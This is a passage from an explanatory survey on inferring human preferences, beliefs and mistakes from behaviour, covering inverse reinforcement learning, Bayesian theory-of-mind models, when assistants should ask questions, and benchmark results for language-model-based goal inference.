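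Any method that infers values from behaviour needs some assumption of this kind, including those used by economists as well as Bayesian theory of mind. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning and conclude that behaviour does not fix preferences, beliefs and discounting without further restrictions. They describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that nobody could predict the effect of a cut from past changes, so Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danes' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, assuming that they chose rationally. They predicted that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would raise revenue, reduce emissions and make most citizens better off. Denmark could check the predictions about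 revenue and emissions if it made the change, but the prediction that people would be better off also assumes that Danes buy the cars that are best for them.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often reach the same judgments. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation.

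An assistant can reasonably start from assumptions that nearly everyone shares, and it may have nothing better. But a shared assumption can still be false, and Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians suggests that people share fewer assumptions than they may think. Mistaken normative assumptions are also unusually hard to detect. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares attributing preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. If the predictions fail, we have a reason to revise the beliefs and desires. But when we attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy those preferences, successful predictions don't show that we have the right ones. The best an observer can do is state the assumptions openly, so that people who reject them know which conclusions to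 doubt.

### Learning how people go wrong

An observer might try to learn a person's mistakes, rather than guess them, from tasks where the person's goal seems clear. Someone playing chess presumably wants to win, so their losing moves show how they plan badly. The observer could then allow for the same weaknesses when inferring what the person wants elsewhere.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned a planner from 8,000 demonstrations and then used it to infer the rewards. The researchers measured how much of the available reward someone would get by acting on the inferred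 rewards.

| What the network assumed or knew | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent follows softmax choice | 79.7% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| No true rewards, but learning starts from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| No true rewards and no such starting point | 2.6% |

The network given neither true rewards nor a sensible starting point did about as badly as we would expect from the theorem. Yet it was the best at predicting what the agents would do when the researchers moved the walls. It predicted 62 to 73 per cent of their actions correctly, depending on the kind of agent, compared with 56 to 64 per cent for the network that started from a near-perfect planner. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore favour the one that had learned almost nothing about what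 the agents wanted.

Learning the planner reduced performance, because the network could only approximate it. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact model of their planning achieved 98.1 per cent of the available reward, while the network given most of the true rewards achieved 86.9 per cent. The successful networks also relied on normative assumptions. One was that an agent has the same biases in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption for real people. Someone also has to supply the "known" rewards. If that person assumed that a father wanted to win at chess when he was losing to please his daughter, the father would look like a poor planner, and an observer who allowed for his poor planning would misread his other choices.

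Another approach is to make a weaker assumption than softmax choice about how people plan. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from choosing badly eventually shrinks to zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending whatever the viewer chose last. But they prove that no method can reliably infer how much the viewer likes each kind of film, because the assumption doesn't constrain how the viewer chooses among the worse options. If the observer assumes instead that the viewer's choices settle into a softmax pattern with a known beta, it can infer the value of every option, given a convention that fixes their total. Anything the observer can infer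 beyond the viewer's favourite therefore depends on the stronger assumption.

Even a correct restriction on the planner may not be enough to separate values from irrationality. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who learn sensibly from experience but misperceive it. Suppose half of the meals at a cafe are good, and a customer notices every good meal but mistakes 40 per cent of the bad ones for good. The share of meals that seem good to him is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. If he misjudges other cafes' meals in the same way, he will choose among them exactly like an unbiased customer whose cafes really are as good as his seem. An observer who sees only where the two customers eat can never tell which is biased, even knowing exactly how both learn.

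Observers could also use people's own judgements of error. If Ben gets home, opens the can and says he took the wrong one, most of us would believe him. But speaking is also behaviour, so his complaint is part of his policy and the degenerate pairs fit it too. Under the greedy pair, he complains because complaining is rewarded. His words are evidence about his values only if we assume that he is trying to tell the truth and knows what he wants. This assumes much less than a complete theory of his biases, so it is one of the more promising replies.

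*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns the human ratings used to train chatbots, criticises methods that give people's answers less weight whenever a question tends to provoke a bias. Such methods also discount the answers of people who avoided the bias. A method that judges answers case by case must be able to recognise a biased one, so it needs a standard for what counts as an error.

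Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that how a person reaches a decision could also be evidence of what they value. They imagine a poker player with a full house. Only one pair of cards could beat her, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his behaviour that he will probably win. Her call fits both explanations, but in the first she calls because she puts her chance of winning above a half, and in the second because she puts it below a half. An observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which she wanted, provided that they knew which part of it represented her chance of winning. Unlike the variables in a computer program, which may be labelled, the parts of a brain have no labels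 to show this.

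## Which further observations narrow the answer

An observation favours one explanation over another only if the two explanations give it different probabilities. To learn more, an observer therefore has to find something that the remaining explanations predict differently.

Say Ben has just bought the can of anchovies. An observer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that he likes anchovies, a 0.2 chance that he mistook the can for tuna, and a 0.3 chance that he is buying for a friend. The observer can check only one of three things. The table uses invented figures to show how likely each check is to give a "yes" under each explanation. The last column shows how likely the observer's best guess is to be right after the check, compared with 0.5 before it.

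| What the observer checks | If he likes anchovies | If he mistook the can | If it is for a friend | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does he buy anchovies again next week? | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.580 |
| Does he look disappointed on opening the can? | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.655 |
| Does he give the can away? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.745 |

The figure of 0.745 is the sum of the probabilities of guessing correctly in two cases. If Ben gives the can away, the observer guesses that it was for a friend, and the probability that he gives it away and this guess is right is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If he doesn't, the observer guesses that he likes anchovies, which adds 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Next week's purchase is the least useful check because it is equally likely whether Ben likes anchovies or has a friend who does.

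The best check also depends on why the observer wants to know. A shopkeeper deciding whether to keep stocking anchovies for Ben only needs to know whether Ben bought them by mistake, not who eats them. Guessing that he didn't would be right 80 per cent of the time. Watching Ben for disappointment would raise this to 94 per cent, but finding out whether he gives the can away wouldn't raise it.

### The same person somewhere else

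Observing an agent in a new environment can distinguish between explanations that fitted its behaviour equally well in the old one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour fits many reward functions. Some reward functions differ only in representation, such as the scale of the rewards, and no experiment on a perfect planner can tell them apart. Others are indistinguishable only because the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in a situation where the difference matters.

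In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, though less than x. The observer can find out by adding walls. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. Then it must value y too. If the discount factor, gamma, is 0.9, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of what x is worth, because the rewards at x would start seven steps later.

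An experimenter who could make any action lead anywhere would need few experiments to learn how much an agent values each square, because one experiment can test many squares at once. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of squares and keeps the winners until only the best square is left, then finds the worst square in the same way. For each remaining square, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent, which shows where the square lies between the two extremes. With 100 squares, seven experiments would find the best, seven more the worst, and another seven would place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

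Nobody can rearrange a person's world so freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze. The agent received a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on each of five others, and nothing elsewhere. One method chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it could, even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, this method's error on the worst-estimated square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. Watching the agent in a single maze left an error of more than 5. These figures depend on the observer knowing that the agent plans perfectly.

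Observers can also compare people who already live in different surroundings. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the behavior of two experts with the same reward function, in sufficiently different environments, reveals that function up to an added constant. Assuming a shared reward function may be reasonable for two robots, but if one shopper buys anchovies and another in a different town buys tuna, they may just have different tastes.

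### Glances and faces

People often check before they act, and an observer can learn from this too. Suppose Ben turns the can round to read the label. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he has the wrong can, and the wrong can would reduce his enjoyment by 1, checking is worth 0.1 to him. He will check if that is more than the effort of turning the can. Someone with a fish allergy might check when only 1 per cent unsure, because they would lose 10 or more from a mistake. Ben's check therefore shows that his doubt multiplied by his potential loss exceeds the small effort of turning the can. An observer who knows either the doubt or the potential loss can estimate the other.

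Facial expressions can help observers separate beliefs from desires better than actions alone. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) told participants about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a different flight, which was safe. She then learns whether John survived. If he did, her reactions before and after the news should be as follows.

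| What Grace wants | What she believes at first | Before the news | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| John to live | He is safe | Pleased | Pleased |
| John to live | He was on the plane | Upset | Pleased |
| John to die | He was on the plane | Pleased | Upset |
| John to die | He is safe | Upset | Upset |

The final reaction shows only what Grace wants. Adding the earlier one also shows what she believed, because her expression changes only if she was wrong. The model combines the two with Bayes' rule:

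P(belief, desire | outcome, both reactions) ∝ P(final reaction | belief, desire, outcome) × P(first reaction | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

In the first experiment, 52 participants saw photographs of only the final reaction. They could tell what Grace had wanted but mostly not what she had believed. In the second, 57 participants saw both reactions, and in all eight versions of the story they rated the correct combination of belief and desire highest. The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements at about 0.95 in both experiments.

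Participants made little use of surprise when it was mixed with pleasure or distress, although a separate group could see it in the photographs. The model also made little use of it, because its likelihoods came from other participants' ratings of how plausible each expression was. The model's close fit to participants' judgments shows that people reason consistently from mind to face and from face to mind, but they could still be wrong about a real Grace, who might hide her delight at a colleague's death.

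An action can also outweigh a facial expression. In another experiment, Grace puts white powder from an unlabelled container in John's coffee. In one version she wants him to live but believes the powder is poison. John survives, and she looks pleased and surprised. Participants correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but wrongly concluded that she had thought the powder was sugar. The model made the same mistake, since people rarely give what they think is poison to someone they want to keep alive. That conclusion is sensible unless somebody forced her, a possibility that neither the story nor the model includes.

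Children can draw some of these inferences. *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, by Wu, Baker and colleagues, reports that children with an average age of 5.9 inferred both belief and desire from whether a character's expression changed. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, studied 122 children with an average age of five. When the character's expression stayed the same, these children inferred what she wanted but not consistently what she believed.

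### Traces

Sometimes the observer arrives after the person has left. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) describes an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone on it. These objects suggest that the receptionist was restless, had little to do, and meant to be back soon. The paper proposes that people reach such conclusions by reconstructing what the absent person did and then working out why.

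In their first experiment, 40 participants saw 23 plans of a small room with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners, and a pile of cookie crumbs. They judged which door someone had come in by and which corner the person was heading for. The model answers the same questions with

P(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

where the sum runs over every path the person might have taken. Efficient paths are more likely, and the person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the way. Suppose there is one door and one shortest path to each goal. The crumbs lie on the path to A, which is 5 squares long, and on the path to C, which is 10, but not on the path to B. The chance of finding crumbs on that exact square is 1/5 if the person was going to A, 1/10 if to C, and practically zero if to B. The observer should therefore think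 A twice as likely as C.

The model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.94. A rival model, which used only features such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal and door, had a correlation of 0.49, even though the researchers had trained it on participants' answers. Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken, and their drawings predicted the first group's judgements well (0.89), which supports the idea that people reconstruct events. When a third group judged whether two piles of crumbs came from one person or two, the model's fit fell to 0.76.

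The participants knew that the person had gone straight to a single goal, but real traces are harder to interpret. An empty anchovy tin and one dirty fork in Ben's kitchen suggest that someone ate the fish alone, but that person could have been Ben or a friend who came round while he was out.

### Words and actions together

In these models, speech is another action whose probability depends on what the speaker wants and believes. Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference from social evaluation* that people draw systematic conclusions about an event from whom others praise or blame for it. If Ben's partner scolds him for never reading labels, we can guess that he brought home the wrong can.

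Instructions are often ambiguous, but actions can clarify them. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) models a player who wants one of four gems and has an assistant to help with the keys and doors. The player makes a plan for both of them, starts to carry it out, and mentions a few of its steps aloud. For each possible gem, the assistant calculates how likely the player's moves and words would be, using a language model to score the words. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost to the player. If the player asks for a red key and there are three, the assistant can use the player's moves to work out which one the player needs.

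The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the player wants. If it has been standing still and assumes this was part of the player's plan, it may conclude that the player wants a gem that requires no help. The calculation therefore uses only the probabilities of the player's actions and words.

Across 30 problems, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone, and 0.31 with actions alone. Guessing would give 0.25. In a household simulator, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The researchers designed the problems to vary how much the words and the actions each revealed, so the size of the advantage from combining them may not carry over to ordinary conversation. But we should expect some advantage when the two kinds of evidence rule out different goals.

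The assistant could also help when it remained unsure which gem the player wanted. In one problem, the player asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. The assistant opens the one that leads to both of the gems the player might want.

### When to ask

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left asking questions to future work. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the assistant's choice by more than the interruption costs:

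value of asking = expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now − cost of interrupting

Suppose an assistant has to order a can of fish for Ben. The fish he wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth 0. After he took the can of anchovies, the probability that he wanted them was 0.64, and it rose to 0.93 when he read the label and kept the can. The table shows the expected utility of ordering immediately and of asking him first, without any deduction for interrupting him.

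| Probability that he wants anchovies | Order at once | Ask, if his answers are always right | Ask, if they are right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

If interrupting Ben carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should ask him when the probability that he wants anchovies is 0.64, but not when it is 0.93. In the second case, an answer that is right nine times in ten has no value, because even if Ben said "tuna", the probability would only fall to 0.60 and the assistant would still order anchovies.

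A question is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. If the wrong fish would make Ben ill, with a utility of −10, ordering anchovies with a 0.93 probability of being right has an expected utility of only 0.93 − 0.07 × 10 = 0.23, and a reliable answer would add 0.77. The assistant gains less from asking when it has a safe alternative. If it could order both tins for an extra 0.05, and neither would harm Ben, it would have no reason to interrupt him.

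Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that combines a cook's words and actions and decides when to ask. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when it is sure of the dish and highest when all the dishes it is considering are equally likely. It asks a question when

−Σ p(g) log p(g) > C × log n

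where p(g) is the probability of dish g, n is the number of plausible dishes, and C is the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. With two equally likely dishes, the robot asks if C is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 0.9, it asks only if C is below 0.47. It then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. For example, "warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

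The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions without telling the robot which recipes were possible. Mistakes are extra steps that the recipe didn't need.

| What the robot used | How often its best guess was right | Mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the cook's stated preferences | 56% | 13.1 |
| The cook's actions | 50% | 11.8 |
| Both | 58% | 4.9 |
| Both, with questions | 75% | 4.1 |

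Combining words and actions greatly reduced the robot's mistakes but hardly improved its best guess. Asking questions did improve the guess, and the robot asked only about two per session. With a larger language model, its best guess was right 79 per cent of the time and it made 3.1 mistakes on average. However, the simulated cooks never made errors or changed their minds, and only three real people tried the system, all from the research group. The rule for when to ask also doesn't account for whether the robot needs the answer yet. If the robot is unsure whether the cook wants red or white sauce, it can fetch the pasta before asking.

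The robot in *PACT* (2026) decides separately whether to ask about a person's goal and whether to ask which object or kind of help they need. For example, an assistant might know that Ben is making lunch and still need to ask which tin to open. In an experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models receive a person's plan and the answers to some questions, then have to list the goals that the person left out. DeepSeek, a language model, supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works when people are vague or evasive.

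### When people know they have an observer

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may act differently to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Both therefore do best when the robot learns what the human wants and the human helps it learn.

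In one example, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, which gives up 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's choice.

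We can also work out when the human should make one of each. If we include the robot's output, one of each yields 1 + 50 = 51, two staples yield 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips yield 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes the human is acting alone would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. This does no harm here, but in other cases an observer who mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour could be badly misled. For example, if a cook walks to a cupboard to show a robot the spare coffee, the robot might conclude that the cook enjoys going to the cupboard, even if the cook doesn't.

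Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations for 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An efficient demonstrator might go straight to the best place on a map and stay there, while one who was teaching would visit the other good places too. The robot learned the rewards better from the teaching demonstrations. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind and found that the human gained more when the robot took into account that the human was teaching. These results show how an ideal pair would behave. Real people may teach badly or not at all, and the robot would then be wrong to treat every action as a lesson. Teaching within one environment also leaves some reward functions indistinguishable, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points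 out.

People seem to arrange things for others to interpret. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, asked 60 participants to put keys on trays so that another player could tell which door each key opened. A model that traded off clarity against walking distance predicted their choices far better (a correlation of 0.954) than one based on distance alone (0.316). Another 50 participants then matched keys to doors. In one room, the key was equally far from both doors, but participants thought it opened door 2, because a helpful designer would have put a key for door 1 in a tray on the left. However, a model based on distance alone predicted this second group's answers almost as well (0.906) as one that assumed a helpful designer (0.949).

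An audience can also make what people say less informative. Suppose that a friend serves Ben anchovy pizza, and Ben says that he loves anchovies. An observer who initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Ben likes anchovies, and who assumes that he tells the truth 95 per cent of the time, would now be 89 per cent sure that he likes them. But if Ben is polite enough to say so 80 per cent of the time even when he dislikes them, the probability should rise only to 34 per cent.

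An observer needs another model to account for deliberate deception. Even if Grace wants John dead, she might put what she believes is sugar in his coffee to seem helpful while she waits for a better opportunity. An observer who considers only what she wants for John will take the sugar as a sign of goodwill. The model also has to include her wish to be trusted and her belief about who is watching. What she does when she thinks she is alone would be better evidence, provided the observer is right that she thinks so.

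## Computing the inference in larger settings

An observer has to predict a person's behaviour separately for every explanation. For Ben and his two cans, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Larger settings have far more explanations to check, and each plan takes longer to compute.

The 2011 food-truck model of Baker and colleagues allowed seven possible rewards for each of three trucks, which gives 343 sets of desires. The student's initial belief divides his confidence among three possibilities for the far parking spot. If each probability can also take seven values, from 0 to 1 in sixths, there are 28 possible initial beliefs and 343 × 28 = 9,604 combinations of belief and desire. The researchers solved one planning problem for each set of desires, and each solution covered every belief.

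The table shows what happens if more trucks visit the campus but there are still only two parking spots.

| Trucks | Sets of desires | Initial beliefs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 343 | 28 | 9,604 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 210 | about 3.5 million |
| 10 | about 282 million | 5,005 | about 1.4 trillion |

The number of possible beliefs grows even faster with more hiding places. With ten trucks and three hidden spots, there are 748 possible arrangements and about 250 trillion ways for the student to divide his confidence among them.

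One shortcut is to track each object's location separately. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a person searching an apartment. Ten objects can be arranged in eight cupboards in more than a billion ways, but tracking each object separately takes only 80 probabilities. However, the model then can't represent some beliefs, such as being sure that the wine and the wine glasses are in the same cupboard without knowing which one.

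### Fewer samples and shorter plans

An observer can also consider a random sample of possibilities. To infer where someone was going from a pile of cookie crumbs, Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated walks through a room and kept those that passed through the crumbs. Most walks missed the crumbs, so they needed more than 300,000 walks for each goal in a room seven squares by seven. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead start at the observed square and trace each walk forwards to the goal and backwards to a possible starting point, so every walk passes through that square. Computer graphics programs trace light backwards from the camera for the same reason, since most of the light from a lamp never reaches the camera.

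The method needs the distance from each square to the goal, so it searches outwards from the goal and keeps the distances it finds to reuse in later steps.

Chandra and colleagues compared the probabilities from 10 samples with those from 1,000, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. In a maze with locked doors, the difference for a figure holding no key was 0.11 with the new method and 0.41 with the older one. When the task was to infer an unfinished word from lettered blocks, the differences were 0.36 and 0.99. The new method is therefore a great improvement, but with 10 samples it still gives rough answers in harder tasks. The observer also has to repeat the calculation for every possible goal.

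Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed to recognise the goals behind bad plans, saves effort on the planning itself, because it never plans further than it needs to. The full procedure is:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses. Give each one a goal from the prior, an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether a few hypotheses hold most of the weight. If they do, draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, make the weights equal, and try to revise each hypothesis.
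3. Move each hypothesis forward one step. If its plan has run out or doesn't cover the present situation, draw a search budget and plan further. Otherwise keep the plan.
4. Multiply each weight by the probability of the observation if the player were following that plan.
5. Divide each weight by the total. The probability of a goal is the combined weight of the hypotheses that include it. Return to step 2.

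A revision in step 2 either changes part of the plan or switches to a goal that looks close to the player's present position. The algorithm accepts the revision with probability α, or always if α is above 1, where

α = [P(observations | new) / P(observations | old)] × correction

The correction stops a hypothesis from gaining probability merely because the algorithm tends to suggest it.

Suppose there are 30 hypotheses, ten for each of three gems. The player takes a step that eight of the blue plans, five of the yellow and one of the red had predicted. If the step has a probability of 0.9 under a plan that predicted it and 0.1 under any other, the weights add up to 7.4 for blue, 5.0 for yellow and 1.8 for red. Dividing by the total of 14.2 gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. The algorithm can measure how concentrated the weights are by squaring their total and dividing by the sum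 of their squares. The result here is 17.5, so the set is about as varied as 17 or 18 equally weighted hypotheses.

The researchers compared SIPS with an observer that tries to plan fully for every goal. The table shows how long each took to start and how often its top guess was right three quarters of the way through a simulated player's moves.

| Task | Possible goals | Start-up, SIPS | Start-up, full planning | Right, SIPS | Right, full planning |
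|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 13 s | 2 s | 67% | 92% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 3 s | 3,326 s | 74% | 33% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 21 s | 687 s | 91% | 56% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 375 s | 18,038 s | 87% | 5% |

SIPS then takes longer over each move because it plans as it goes, but in the keys task the average is still under a second. The gain in speed is clear, but the gain in accuracy is less clear because the full planner mostly failed to finish planning within its limit of 250,000 updates. When the researchers focused the full planner on the path the player was going to take, it was right every time in the server task. The comparison may also favor SIPS because some of the test paths came from the model of planning it assumes.

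### Proposing goals and checking them

These runs used ten hypotheses per goal, so the work still grows with the number of goals. In the puzzles used in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the goal can be any English word that the blocks can spell, which gives between 145 and 807 possible goals per puzzle. The paper's algorithm considers only a few of them. A model trained on the letter patterns of English generates words that would complete what the player has built, and a planner then checks whether the player's moves make sense for each word.

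For example, when the player puts "i" on top of "nk", the letter model may suggest "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", the letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but nobody who wanted to spell it would bury the "p". The planner therefore gives "pink" a low weight, and it soon drops out. The weight of a new suggestion is

P(goal, plan and moves) / P(the letter model suggests that goal)

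so a word doesn't become more probable just because it comes to mind easily.

Checking 807 words over ten moves takes 807,000 search steps, at 100 steps per word for each move. Keeping two hypotheses and adding two suggestions after each move takes about 13,000 steps, even though each new suggestion has to be checked against all the earlier moves.

The researchers asked 100 people to guess the words and measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and did best with only two hypotheses. The model that considered every word scored 0.31, and the letter model alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, but people and the combined model also made some of the same mistakes. In one puzzle with a misleading start, both kept guessing "atom" and "custom" because those words had come up early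 and the correct word had not.

### Language models inside the calculation

No list covers all the goals people have in everyday life, so some systems use a language model to propose explanations for an action, to estimate how likely the action is under each explanation, or both.

BIP-ALM, Jin and colleagues' system, uses one for the first of these jobs. They tested it on MMToM-QA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment. It has 600 two-choice questions, half about what the person believes and half about what she wants. In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table and keeps searching, and the question is whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass.

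BIP-ALM converts the video and an accompanying text into a list of facts and actions. It then compares the two answers by multiplying ratios:

odds = product over actions of [P(action | first answer) / P(action | second answer)] × ratio for the beliefs

BIP-ALM gets the probability of each action from a small language model trained on other simulated households, where a conventional system would use a planner. If walking past the glass has a probability of 0.9 for someone who wants a cupcake and 0.05 for someone who wants a glass, and nothing else favours either goal, the odds are 18 to 1 in favour of the cupcake.

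BIP-ALM answered 76.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for people. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, scored 44.0 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the person opened a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V identified her goal correctly only 4 per cent of the time, apparently because it treated opening the container as evidence that she wanted something inside. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) extends the method to scenes with several people, where the system must also infer what one person believes about another's goal.

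BIP-ALM takes its hypotheses from the answer choices, and its designers decided in advance which mental states to include. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand both jobs to a language model. It proposes a few values for each unknown, such as what a person saw or believes, and estimates every probability in the calculation. The system starts with as few unknowns as possible and adds more, or looks further back in time, if that raises

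utility = −(uncertainty about the answer) − (cost per unknown × number of unknowns)

Uncertainty is measured here as entropy, as it was for the robot that decides when to question a cook. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. The system must infer whether she believes they are fresh. Its first model considers only what she may have seen and gives each answer a probability of 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the cost is 0.04, so the utility, which is the negative of their sum, is −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so the system adds her goal and her action to the model. She is putting the roses in a bouquet, which suggests that she thinks they are fresh.

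The threshold is easy to meet. With two possible answers and a cost of 0.04, the system would stop as soon as one answer reached a probability of about 0.64. Zhang and colleagues also report that the system sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges the probabilities of similar ones, or leaves out a relevant unknown.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes thought-tracing, a procedure much like SIPS. A language model first infers what the person could perceive and writes four hypotheses about what is in the person's mind. After each action, it rates how likely the action was under each hypothesis, choosing from six options ranging from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The algorithm converts these ratings into weights, replaces weak hypotheses with copies of strong ones, and rewords the hypotheses if they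 become too similar. It doesn't use a planner, so its results depend on the language model's judgment of how people act.

Working out what the person perceived was the most important step. With GPT-4o, leaving it out lowered the score on one benchmark by 16.2 points, while giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered it by 4.2. Models of that period were poor at judging how things look from another position. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 37 of them in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*. All did better than chance at judging intentions, but none beat chance at choosing the picture that showed what a doll facing some cans would see.

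The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) splits the work in a similar way when it builds something with a human partner. A language model predicts what the partner would do under each possible goal, then compares the predictions with what the partner did.

### Comparing the scores

The table gives the main results on MMToM-QA. "Directly" means that the model answered without a Bayesian procedure.

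| Who or what answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120 of the 600 | 93.0% |
| GPT-4V, directly | All 600 | 44.0% |
| BIP-ALM | All 600 | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, directly | All 600 | 44.0% |
| AutoToM, using GPT-4o | All 600 | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o, directly | 200, text only, names replaced by letters | 56.5% |
| Thought-tracing, using GPT-4o | The same 200 | 60.0% |
| Thought-tracing with step-by-step reasoning, using GPT-4o | The same 200 | 69.0% |
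| o1, directly | The same 200 | 76.5% |

GPT-4o's scores differ by 12.5 points between the two sets of questions, so the table can't show whether AutoToM is better than thought-tracing. *MindZero* (2026) reran thought-tracing on all 600 questions for this reason. It also ran AutoToM with small language models. When their output was unreadable, it counted every answer as equally likely, so those scores partly measure how well a model follows a format.

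Newer systems have done much better. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports 88.3 per cent for its system, PDDL-MIND, and 77.4 per cent when the system skips the step that verifies its work. The paper also lists AutoToM at 83.0 per cent, presumably for a later version. PIP-ToM, from *Who Knows What* (2026), scored 95.0 per cent with GPT-4o and 95.5 per cent with the newer GPT-5.4, both above the human score. Changing the language model made little difference, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o's 44.0 per cent must come from the procedure around it.

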